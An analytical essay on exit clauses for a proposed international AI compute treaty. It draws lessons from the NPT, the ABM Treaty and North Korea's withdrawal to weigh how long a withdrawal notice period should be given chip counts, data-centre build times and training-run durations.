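Governments may refuse to join a treaty they can't leave, so negotiators usually include a way out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member has to give three months' notice and explain what the events were, but no court or council has to agree with its decision.

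The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had a similar withdrawal clause, requiring six months' notice. President George W. Bush used it in December 2001. He said the United States needed missile defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and didn't accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake but accepted that it was lawful. The day after the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms agreement.

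If a change in the general security situation counts as extraordinary, almost any development in AI will too. A government could point to a rival's new model, an outsider's data centre or an election. The notice period therefore constrains governments more than the required reason does, because they can simply assert a reason but have to wait out the notice period.

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that even a notice period can fail. In March 1993 it announced its withdrawal, then suspended it one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it declared that it was leaving and needed to give only the remaining day's notice. Many governments said it had to start the three months again. As Finke notes, the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

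A drafter could close that loophole with one sentence requiring a suspended notice period to start again. It is harder to deal with a country that uses its membership to prepare and then leaves lawfully. An AI treaty could require inspections to continue throughout the notice period and keep a country liable for breaches it committed as a member. It could also require the country to return any chips it received for joining, though the country might refuse.

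Leaving out an exit clause wouldn't stop a government determined to withdraw. Under the Vienna Convention, a member of a treaty with no exit clause can normally withdraw only if all the others consent or if the parties clearly meant to allow it. But a government can also try to justify leaving by claiming that circumstances have fundamentally changed in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely example would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. With an exit clause, the other members would at least know the date of a withdrawal.

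He recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly such an outsider could build. In his scenario, a country that had been well behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building the data centre. The members need to be free to resume before it finishes. The fastest announced schedule for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, is 12 months, but the fastest completion of a frontier facility so far took about four. Four months is short for a treaty, as about 72% of the 86 agreements that other researchers analysed required longer notice.

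Finke assumes that the members can't detect the outsider's chips in advance or stop them from arriving. If the members tracked chips from the factory, as most proposals for a pause would require, they would know earlier and could safely allow a longer notice period. But an outsider that took over an existing data centre wouldn't need four months.

The notice period also depends on where the limit is set. Finke assumes a cap near today's largest training runs. About 100 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in four months, and a company can install 100 chips in an ordinary server room in a few weeks. On Finke's reasoning, the notice period would shrink to weeks as well.

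A short notice period is risky for the members who stay, because a country that leaves is a bigger danger to them than most outsiders. It already has data centres, and it could spend the notice period preparing and begin a large run on the first day it was free. If a frontier run takes four to six months, as Fithian estimates for GPT-6 Astra, four months' notice would give the others eight to ten months before the new model was finished. That is enough if they can restart in two months. Three weeks' notice would give them five to seven months, or less if the country had secretly begun early. It would make more sense to base the notice period on how long the remaining members need to restart, and to let them shorten it together if an outsider began to catch up.
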